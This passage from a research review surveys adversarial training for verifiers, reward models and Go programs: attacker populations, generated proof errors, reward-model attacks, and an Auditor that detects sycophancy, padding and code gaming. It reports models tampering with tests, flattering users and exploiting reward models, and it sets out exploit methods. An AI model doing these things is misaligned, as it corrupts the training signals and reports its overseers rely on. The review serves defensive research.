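| Success rate of jailbreaks (lower is better) | 8.2% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

With jailbreaks, the population accounted for 2.3 of the 3.6 points gained, and the peer comparison accounted for the other 1.3. Refusals on harmless prompts stayed between 3.7% and 3.9%. In the repository results, each accounted for half the gain, but this split rests on differences of only two flaws.

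### What diversity contributed

Without eviction and the diversity bonus, accuracy on code changes fell from 64.8% to 63.6%. The population of copies also became narrower, with its coverage of the six hiding features falling from 5.4 to 3.2. Five in 12 training runs collapsed, up from one in 12.

How the system replaced evicted members made little difference. Using an exact copy of a strong member, instead of an altered copy or a blend, lowered the score by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

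The loss of accuracy did not come from noisier training. If ρ is the correlation between two peers' rewards on the same task, the variance of the advantage is 2(1 − ρ) times what it would be with the batch average. In the full method, ρ was 0.60 and the ratio was 0.80. Without eviction and the bonus, ρ rose to 0.86 and the ratio fell to 0.28, so the updates should have been steadier. Pahwa and colleagues conclude that when peers behave alike, comparing them gives less information about which choices work. They therefore describe the population as a "precondition" for the comparison, not as a separate source of gain.

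This experiment removed eviction and the diversity bonus together, so some of the 1.2 points may come from replacing weak members rather than from variety. The six features describe how an attacker hides a flaw, and different methods of hiding flaws may exploit the same weakness in the reviewer. The researchers did not train a reviewer on one method and test it on another.

The kinds of flaw were fixed in advance because each needed an exploit that already worked. The main experiment used seven, and the attacker was told which one to use and where to put it. The attacker could therefore find new ways to hide a known kind of flaw but could not discover new kinds.

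The reviewer also scored 62.3% on changes written by an attacker from a separate run. No other reviewer was tested on those changes, so we can't tell from this score whether the population made the reviewer more robust to new attackers. Pahwa and colleagues don't report training a fresh attacker against the finished reviewer, a test that exposed many remaining weaknesses after Rainbow Teaming.

In unfamiliar software, the best reviewer caught only 53.0% of flawed changes at a threshold that rejected 10% of clean ones, compared with 42.4% after supervised training alone. A simple classifier that used the size of a change and counts of added or removed checks reached a balanced accuracy of 57.9%, so part of the reviewer's score could come from such clues.

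More varied training material helped almost as much as the full population method. When Pahwa and colleagues added six applications and five kinds of flaw, accuracy on the same unseen applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 69.0%, was on missing authorization checks, and the added material included more flaws of this kind.

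## Can generated errors stand in for a trained attacker?

Generated errors can partly replace a trained attacker. A program or a language model adds a chosen kind of error to correct work, and the verifier trains on the result. Experimenters decide how varied the errors are, so the mix doesn't collapse during training. But the errors don't respond to what the verifier has learned, and they often differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. The most direct evidence comes from ProofVerifier, a set of models that judge mathematical proofs. Training on varied faulty proofs made these models more accurate, but the experiments don't separate the effect of variety from that of having more data.

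### Three ways to break a proof

If p is a prime greater than 3, then p² − 1 is divisible by 24. Since p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1), a short proof has three steps:

1. p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8.
2. p is not a multiple of 3, so dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2. If the remainder is 1, then 3 divides p − 1. If it is 2, then 3 divides p + 1. Either way, 3 divides the product.
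3. 8 and 3 have no common factor, so the product is divisible by 8 × 3 = 24.

An error operator is a rule for turning correct work into faulty work. One operator drops a case from a proof. If it deletes the case of remainder 2 from step 2, the proof still covers 7 and 13 but not 5 or 11.

Another operator applies a theorem whose condition isn't met. Step 3 uses the fact that if two numbers divide n and have no common factor, their product also divides n. The operator could rewrite the proof to show that p² − 1 is divisible by 4 and by 6, and conclude that it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24. But 4 and 6 share a factor of 2, so the theorem doesn't apply. For example, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24.

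A third operator masks a step and has a language model fill it in. With the reasoning in step 1 hidden, the model might write that both numbers are even, so their product is divisible by 8. This is a mistake, because two even numbers guarantee only a factor of 4, as 2 × 6 = 12 shows. But the model might also write a correct step, such as setting p = 2k + 1, so that p² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and using the fact that either k or k + 1 is even.

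Someone therefore has to check that the new proof is wrong. Checking the conclusion doesn't help, because all three broken proofs end with a true statement.

In formal logic, a program can check that a generated error is really an error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a correct chain of deductions and use a template to corrupt one step. For most kinds of error, a symbolic prover then tests whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, and Chi and Wang discard the example if it does. The prover recomputes the later steps from the corrupted conclusion, so the rest of the chain is consistent with the error. Chi and Wang translate the correct and corrupted chains into English with the same names and background, which gives the verifier less chance to tell them apart by wording.

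Chi and Wang used these pairs to train verifiers that judge reasoning step by step. When a verifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose among eight answers to logic problems, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591. The training carried over only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the F1 score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. Chi and Wang note that their templates limit the variety of errors.

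### The coupling hypothesis

Software developers have used inserted errors for more than four decades to find gaps in their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" that becomes "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on each copy, called a mutant. If a mutant passes every test, the developers have found something that their tests don't check.

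Real bugs are usually more complex than these changes. Mutation testing therefore relies on the coupling hypothesis, which says that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. If something similar is true of verifiers, a short list of error operators could protect against many errors not on the list.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) checked the hypothesis on 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that would have caught it. The researchers generated mutants on the lines that each fix changed and, for 70% of the bugs, found at least one mutant that the old tests missed and the new test caught. A developer who had seen such a mutant earlier and written a test for it would have had a good chance of catching the bug. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) found a similar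 rate in a different collection, where 262 of 357 real faults (73%) were coupled to mutants.

The result depends on where the mutants are. In *IBIR* (2020), ordinary mutation testing with 100 mutants per bug produced a coupled fault for less than 1% of the target bugs. A method that used bug reports to guide the changes produced one for about 16%, with five mutants per bug. The Google study placed its mutants on the lines that developers later changed, which may explain much of its higher figure.

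The Google researchers also examined 50 of the bugs that had no coupled mutant. Stronger or additional operators could have helped with 27 of them. For the other 23, the researchers found no obvious operator, because the mistake lay in something like a configuration or a higher-level specification. Adding more mutants of the same kind wouldn't have helped much either, because on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests caught all of them or none.

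### Why a learned verifier may behave differently

A software test runs the program and compares its result with the expected one, so it catches any fault that changes the result, whatever the code looks like. A learned verifier has no such guarantee, because it may learn to recognize traces that the operator leaves in the text, such as an abrupt jump where it removed a case.

The hypothesis is also about bugs that programmers make by accident. If training on simple errors protected a verifier against 70% of complex ones, that might be enough if the errors were accidental. But a prover in reinforcement learning earns reward for whatever the verifier accepts, so training would push the prover toward the remaining 30%.

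Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that learning to spot inserted errors can transfer poorly to a model's own errors, even when the two kinds are nearly identical. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. One-fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. The researchers designed these errors to resemble mistakes such models make.

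For multiplication, they checked how closely the inserted errors resembled real mistakes. They collected 100 real mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 inserted errors for each step where one had occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the real mistakes appeared digit for digit among the inserted errors.

Yet the Gemma model recognized 83% of inserted multiplication errors and only 20% of real ones. The Qwen model's recognition rate was also lower for real errors than for inserted ones, falling from 100% to 78% in multiplication and from 94% to 8% in Sudoku. This is probably because a model makes real mistakes where it finds the wrong result plausible, while random insertion often puts errors where the model can tell the result is wrong. These models were checking work like their own. A separate verifier might not share the prover's blind spots, although the two often come from the same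 model family.

### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) faced this question when they trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that points out problems in code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and check that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

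The inserted bugs were more severe than those that reviewers had found in ChatGPT's ordinary code, and harder for people to spot. Some of that difference arises because the comparison included only natural bugs that people had already caught. But the difference still affected training, and CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

But critics trained only on unmodified code, without inserted bugs, did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation. McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings were the cause, because people agreed less about a critique's quality when they had no known bug to check it against. If so, the inserted bugs, though unrealistic, were valuable mainly because the researchers knew where they were.

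Work on models that repair software supports the same conclusion. *BugPilot* (2025) compared bugs inserted on purpose with bugs that coding agents caused by accident while adding features. Models trained on the accidental bugs did 2% better with half as many training examples. Models can still learn general skills from inserted bugs. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent breaks working machine-learning code wherever it sees an opportunity, without a list of error types. After training to repair such code, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model resolved 33% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, up from 24%. Some of that gain may come from practice with large code projects, which a verifier wouldn't need.

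Asking a language model for realistic errors doesn't always work. In early experiments by Wu, Kapur and their colleagues, models often generated mistakes that were implausible or explicitly identified as mistakes in the output.

### ProofVerifier

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, mostly let models make their own mistakes. They trained verifiers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to judge complete proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier writes an analysis and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the verdict is right. The training proofs vary in three respects:

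- **Problem source:** mathematical olympiads, the Putnam Competition for undergraduates and a small amount of student work.
- **Prompting method:** a model rewrites a reference proof, writes its own proof from scratch, refills masked steps, or changes the wording or language of an existing proof.
- **Generator model:** DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The prompting methods tend to produce different errors. Proofs written from scratch often cite theorems that don't exist or prove only one direction of an if-and-only-if claim. Refilled proofs more often miss a condition or leave part of the question unanswered. Rewritten proofs are usually correct but sometimes contain a small mistake that is hard to spot in a long argument.

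Because nobody planted these errors, Yang and colleagues had to find out which proofs were wrong. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked samples from each combination of source, method and generator, and the researchers discarded any combination where people agreed with the models too rarely. Of 30 combinations, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checking took less than 100 hours, while labeling every proof by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more.

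This procedure works least well for subtle errors. Eight of the 10 combinations with proofs written from scratch passed, but only four of the 11 with refilled proofs did. In one rejected combination, people agreed with the models on only 47% of the refilled proofs that the models had marked as faulty. The unanimity rule also removes proofs on which the models disagree, which probably include many of the most useful examples. If all three models miss a flaw, the proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

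Yang and colleagues tested the verifiers on 238 human-labeled proofs for questions outside the training data. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the largest. Their breakdown by error type implies that the smaller verifier went from rejecting about 44% of faulty proofs to about 57%, while its false rejection rate stayed near 10%. On two test sets built by other researchers, its accuracy rose by 4.9 and 8.2 points.

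### Variety or volume?

To test whether variety mattered, Yang and colleagues retrained the smallest verifier three times, each time with less variety in one respect.

| Training data | Accuracy | Data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 76.8% | 100% |
| Fewer prompting methods | 69.9% | 32.2% |
| Fewer problem sources | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Fewer generator models | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Each cut also removed 56% to 68% of the data, so the lower accuracy could come from less variety, less data or both. Because the number of training steps stayed the same, the verifier trained on each remaining proof more often. With fewer prompting methods, it scored below the 71.6% it had reached before training, possibly because it had overfitted to a narrow set.

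Volume may not be the whole explanation, because cutting generator models removed more data than cutting problem sources but lowered accuracy less. The difference is only 1.2 points, though, or about three of the 238 proofs. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would give a fairer comparison.

The test proofs also came from a similar mix of sources, methods and generators, so removing any part of the training data made it less like the test. A verifier could also use the same shortcuts on both, such as judging a proof by its style. GPT-5-mini's rewrites of olympiad proofs supplied 1,252 correct examples and 75 faulty ones, while DeepSeek-R1's refilled proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad supplied 80 correct and 635 faulty. A verifier could do fairly well by accepting proofs that read like the GPT-5-mini rewrites and rejecting those that read like the DeepSeek-R1 proofs.

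Yang and colleagues partly tested whether their verifiers relied on style by having a language model rewrite the test proofs in three other styles. On the rewritten proofs, the smallest verifier beat its untrained version by 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 on the originals. Its larger gain on one of the outside test sets suggests it had learned more than style.

### What a fixed list covers

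Any list of operators starts with someone's idea of how proofs go wrong. *AdvancedMathBench*, the source of the strict eight-pass verifier described at the start, sorts errors in advanced proofs into ten types and counts them for two models. The table shows the counts for GPT-5.5, the best prover in the study, first in proofs it wrote and then in other faulty proofs it accepted as a verifier.

| Type of error | In its own failed proofs | In faulty proofs it accepted |
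|---|---|---|
| Trying to prove the wrong thing | 27 | 0 |
| Misreading the problem | 14 | 11 |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 0 |
| Misapplied theorem | 2 | 1 |
| Unjustified leap | 13 | 51 |
| Circular reasoning | 4 | 3 |
| False mathematical statement | 8 | 5 |
| Calculation error | 1 | 15 |
| Incomplete argument | 1 | 14 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 1 | 11 |
| Other | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 112 |

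The three operators in the worked example produce incomplete arguments, misapplied theorems and an unjustified leap in the refilled step. Those three types account for only 16 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures as a prover, or 17%. The most common failure was misjudging whether the claim was true, for example by looking for a counterexample to a true statement. Editing a correct proof would hardly ever produce that error, though asking a model to write a proof from scratch could. Another 13 failures fit none of the ten types.

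The same three types are a much better guide to what verifiers miss. They account for 66 of the 112 faulty proofs (59%) that GPT-5.5 accepted. Simple operators may therefore be better at producing errors that verifiers overlook than at imitating strong provers. However, these are counts rather than rates, so GPT-5.5 may have accepted few misapplied theorems only because the test contained few.

### Errors that don't adapt

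If experimenters set a fixed generator to omit a case in a tenth of its proofs, it will still do so at the end of training. This prevents collapse onto a few kinds of error, but wastes examples on errors the verifier already catches. Suppose the verifier now accepts 1% of proofs with a missing case and 40% of proofs with a misapplied theorem. A trained attacker would switch to misapplied theorems, while the fixed generator would keep producing both errors at the same rates as before.

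*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a trained attacker for this reason. The attacker is a generator that rewrites single correct steps. It receives a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the verifier's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator.

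The researchers then used the verifier to guide other models in solving problems. On average, the models' accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with the strongest alternative, though the gain was only 1.3 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 for gpt-oss-20b. The alternatives included verifiers trained on fixed data, but they differed from the researchers' verifier in other ways as well. The experiment measured how much the verifier helped a solver, not how well it resists attack. To decide whether each rewritten step was wrong, a program compared its text, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so a correct step in an unusual form could count as an error and train the verifier to reject good work.

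Several methods combine generated errors with some adaptation. Pahwa and colleagues' attackers received a known type of code flaw and learned only how to hide it. CriticGPT's programmers were also adaptive attackers, since they looked for bugs that the current critic missed, and the researchers updated that critic twice. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a bug-inserting agent based on how often a repair model fixes its bugs, and penalizes bugs that are too easy or too hard. It also turns the repair model's failed attempts into new bugs, so the supply of natural mistakes changes as the model improves.

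Experts can add errors that neither approach finds. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of flawed solutions with expert notes. Experts revised or rewrote some of the solutions, in the hope that these would cover errors that adversarial training alone would miss.

A simpler option for a proof verifier would be to measure how often it accepts each operator's output and generate more of the errors it misses, with a minimum share for every operator so that one kind of error doesn't crowd out the rest. But this would only change the mix of errors that existing operators produce, and a prover trained against the verifier could still find others.

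## Does training on several kinds of attack protect against others?

A model trained on several kinds of attack usually resists those kinds, and new attacks on it take more effort. But most new attacks still succeed, even when they are from the same family as the ones in training. Protection against unrelated attacks is weaker and less predictable, although in one study a defense trained against flattery also prevented most padding. The evidence comes from reward models that score chat responses, programs that play Go, and a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Few comparisons keep the amount of training data equal, so it is often unclear whether variety or volume helped.

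### Four attacks on a reward model

The most direct test is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. The researchers trained document retrievers, rerankers (which sort the documents a retriever finds) and reward models. Their main reward model is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that scores chat responses.

Each test starts with a prompt, a good response, and a worse response that the reward model correctly scores lower. The attacker edits the worse response until it outscores the good one or until 512 steps have passed. At each step it tries up to 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16. The researchers ran this search with three kinds of edit:

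- **Character edits** insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- **Guided swaps** replace tokens with others that should raise the score, according to the reward model's own gradients.
- **Language-model swaps** replace words with others that a language model predicts would fit the context.

They also tested sentence injection, which adds an unrelated sentence to the good response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

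To train against an attack, the researchers made one small change to each response and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s(x) is the score of the original response, s(x′) is the score of the changed one, and w sets the strength of the training. The penalty applies only when the change raises the score.

Two other training methods don't match any of the attacks. One shifts the tokens' embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and the other teaches the model to give paraphrases similar scores. None of the methods trained on language-model swaps, so this attack tests whether protection transfers to an attack not used in training.

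### What transferred

The researchers trained models with each method at several strengths, then calculated the rank correlation between training strength and the number of edits an attack needed. A correlation near 1 means that stronger training consistently made the attack harder.

For the reward model, protection transferred well among the three kinds of edit. Training on guided swaps correlated with robustness to guided swaps (0.87), character edits (0.91) and language-model swaps (0.72). Training on character edits gave similar figures. Training on injected sentences also helped against all three kinds of edit, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.64, but training on edits gave little protection against injected sentences.

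The pattern was different for rerankers. Stronger training on character edits made them more vulnerable to injected sentences, and training on injected sentences made them slightly more vulnerable to character edits. Transfer between families of attack therefore depends on the model as well as the attacks.

A rank correlation measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. The table shows how often attacks on the reward model succeeded at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in parentheses. Combined training used every method except paraphrasing, which had helped little.

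| Training | Character edits | Guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| Character edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
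| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

Combined training protected against each attack at least as well as the method designed for that attack. It cut the success rates of character edits and guided swaps by about 31 percentage points each. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

The success rate of language-model swaps fell by only 2.3 points. The attack still became harder, as the average number of steps rose from 48.6 to 83.1. Part of this increase comes from counting every failed attack as 512 steps. Without the failures, the averages would be about 45 and 70.

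Variety contributed little to this gain. Training on guided swaps alone raised the average attack length to 76.2 steps, and adding the other methods increased it by only about seven more. For rerankers, combined training raised the average from 87.6 steps to 116, but training on character edits alone raised it to 115.

The 97% success rate may overstate the remaining weakness, because the test assumes that an edited response is still worse than the good one. Language-model swaps usually produce readable text, and a swap could improve a response by replacing a wrong name with the right one.

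Making reward models larger did not reliably protect them either. The researchers also attacked Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool.

### Less reward hacking in later training

The researchers then used the reward models to train chat models by reinforcement learning. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used reward models of the same size, some with combined adversarial training and some without. Gemini 3 Flash compared the chat models' answers on 1,774 prompts.

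The chat model trained with the hardened reward model won 46.1% of comparisons against the other chat model, lost 39.9%, and tied the rest. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. The chat models trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from their starting point.

These results suggest less reward hacking, though the researchers didn't count exploits directly. Better general accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gain. A more strongly hardened reward model had a higher loss than the unhardened one on ordinary held-out comparisons, yet it produced a better chat model. The researchers didn't train chat models with reward models hardened against a single attack, so it's unknown how much the variety of attacks contributed.

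### Finding exploits through disagreement

A prover in training writes whole answers instead of editing existing ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker that also writes whole responses. Their method, Adv-RM, doesn't need problems with known answers. It looks for responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The attacker's reward is

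R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise,

where R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's. T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and C is large enough that falling short of T is always worse. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once a response passes T, the attacker gains most by making it look bad to the second model.

They first attacked three large reward models. According to human annotators, between 79% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The attacker found a different exploit in each model:

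- A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt.
- A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long response.
- A 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

Attacks transferred weakly in some cases involving the Skywork model, but not between the two Nemotron models. Each model may have its own main weakness, or each attacker may have settled on the first exploit that worked.

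Bukharin and colleagues hardened an 8-billion-parameter reward model by pairing each attack with an ordinary response and labeling the ordinary one as better. In each round, they added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Chat models trained with the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one.

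The longer period of stable training is good evidence that the hardening was useful, because the chat models were not trained to find disagreement between two reward models. The attacker's failure is weaker evidence, because the attacker gets little reward for a response that both reward models wrongly score highly. It may therefore stop succeeding while the two models still share weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues also didn't test the hardened model against standard attacks of other kinds, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* points out.

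Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting chat models worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. They did not test this by adding the same number of more varied attacks.

### Flattery, padding and gamed tests

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate detector. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. An attacker, called the Hacker, learns to write responses that score well and also get past the Auditor. Its reward is

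R + λ log A,

where R is the reward model's score. The usual penalty for leaving the base model applies as well.

The method has no separate rounds. Initially, the Hacker gets five updates for each one the Auditor gets. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is evading it. It also trains on a store of up to 1,000 earlier attacks that it had missed, which helps it keep detecting old exploits. A chat model then trains on the reward R · A^γ, where γ sets how heavily the Auditor's suspicion counts, so a suspicious response gets a low reward even if the reward model scores it highly.

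Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit. In sycophancy, a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. In length bias, it pads its responses. In code gaming, it tampers with the tests or writes code that passes only the visible ones. The table shows how chat models behaved after training with Auditors that had learned from different exploits. Lower numbers are better.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
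|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Transfer between sycophancy and length bias was strong. An Auditor trained on either one reduced the other about 90% as much as a specialized Auditor did. The same two Auditors reduced code gaming only 23% to 31% as much as an Auditor specialized for it. The Auditor trained on code gaming reduced sycophancy and length bias about half as much as the specialized Auditors did.

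That last result is surprising, because Auditors trained on code gaming hardly recognized the other two kinds of exploit, and Auditors trained on those hardly recognized code gaming. Their detection scores were between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One possible explanation is that an inaccurate Auditor still lowers many rewards, which weakens training in general and so reduces every kind of reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues don't report how helpful or accurate the chat models were in these transfer tests, so we can't rule this out from the table.

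The exploits also transferred. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Exploits that look unrelated can therefore have something in common, though it may lie in the model that learns them rather than in the reward model.

The Auditor trained on all three exploits was nearly as good as each specialist, but this shows only that one detector can learn several exploits. Training on two of them and testing on the third would show whether variety helps against an exploit the Auditor wasn't trained on.

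Beigi and colleagues also compared their method with others on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Code gaming occurred in 56.9% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning, 36.4% with Adv-RM, 32.3% when they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's attacks, and 18.4% with the Auditor. They suggest that Adv-RM misses these exploits because its two reward models learned the same biases and therefore give them similar scores. The gap between retraining and the Auditor shows that how a defender uses the attacks can matter as much as where they come from.

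### Go programs that kept losing

The strongest evidence against general robustness comes from attempts to make programs that play the board game Go harder to exploit. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to propose moves and evaluate positions, and it searches through possible continuations. Researchers had earlier trained an attacker that got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs.

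Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. The second was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The third was to build a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, in case that type caused the vulnerability.

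The first two defenses worked against the original attacker, but all three failed against new attackers. In the table, "search" means the number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

| Defense | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
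| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Only the gift attack belongs to a different family. It leads KataGo to give up two stones that it can't win back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developers added positions from both December attacks to its training, but another cyclic attack still beat the May 2024 version.

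After nine rounds, the defender could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker from an early version of the original one, without exposing it to any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of its games after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

The defenses were still partly effective. When the defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the new attacker won only 4% of games. More search also helped the December 2023 version of KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, the cyclic attacker won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

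### Many weaknesses within one family

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why fixing its weakness to one cyclic attack left it vulnerable to so many others. Rings can differ in size, in whether the stones inside them are safe, in how close each group is to capture, and in other ways, which together produce an enormous number of situations. KataGo learns little about rings because they are rare when it plays against itself. An attacker finds one or two flaws more or less by chance and then has little incentive to find others.

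This is diversity collapse within a single family of attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that variations within the cyclic family made little difference to how hard the attacks were for people to counter, but the network did not generalize smoothly between them. If two attacks count as separate weaknesses when repairing one does not stop the other, the cyclic family contains many weaknesses.

In the nine-round experiment, each attacker started from the previous one's weights and all nine used rings, so it does not test whether more varied attackers would have worked better. Tseng and colleagues list diversity in training as a major gap. They found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing power than finding it, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might lead to full protection. But finding attacks used 18 times as much computing power, so a much larger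 collection would require a more efficient search.

A later result is more encouraging. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network in one Go program. In 24 games from the original cyclic attacker, this lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The result doesn't settle the question, because they did not train a new attacker against their program, and KataGo's hardened versions had also resisted the original attacker.

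### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), an older study with human attackers, controlled the amount of data more carefully than most of these experiments. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether a sentence follows from a passage. This is similar to a verifier's task, although the passages were book excerpts, not mathematical solutions.

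Wallace and colleagues had three groups of paid workers each write 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages, in 20 rounds of 550. The first group wrote without a model. The second received a bonus for each sentence that fooled a fixed model, and the third for each one that fooled a model retrained after every round. The researchers then trained a model on each group's sentences and tested it on nearly 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

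For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the best results. By the end, the model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, and the model trained on the second group's sentences came in between. The third group's model did this with about 10% less usable data, because more of that group's sentences failed a label check.

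The attacks on the retrained model used more varied words and sentence structures than the ordinary sentences. They were also harder and contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer, so variety may explain only part of the gain. The test measured general accuracy on familiar passages and did not include a new attack on the finished model. Still, the difference between the second and third groups supports retraining the target during the search, as Active Attacks does.

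*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also kept the amount of data nearly equal. In combined training, each response had only one changed version, chosen at random from character edits, guided swaps and injected sentences. Each kind therefore supplied about a third as many examples as it did when used alone, yet protection against all three was as good or better. However, the combined model also trained on shifted embeddings, and some of its penalties may have been stronger than those in the table's single-method rows.

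The other comparisons are less conclusive. Bukharin and colleagues changed the number of attacks but not their variety. Beigi and colleagues don't say whether the Auditor trained on all three exploits saw more examples than the specialists. The agent-hardening tests by He and colleagues and the population tests by Pahwa and colleagues changed other things besides variety.

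## How much attack strength is worth giving up for variety?

Giving up some attack strength for variety is worthwhile as long as the attacker still produces enough successful attacks on each weakness for the verifier to learn from. Beyond that point, more variety makes the training worse. That point depends mostly on whether fixing one weakness also helps with others, and experimental results on this conflict. The measurements come mainly from chat models and image classifiers, not from verifiers of reasoning.

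### Three meanings of strength

The most common measure of an attacker's strength is its success rate. Strength can also mean how severe each failure is. A verifier that gives a wrong proof 9 points out of 10 has failed worse than one that gives it 6. A third meaning is search effort, the amount of computation used for each attack.

Severity is probably the easiest of these to give up. DiveR-CT (Zhao, Xu and colleagues) argues that there is little reason to prefer an attack that a classifier scores at 0.96 to one scored at 0.83. The classifier is imperfect, and a person might rank the two in the opposite order.

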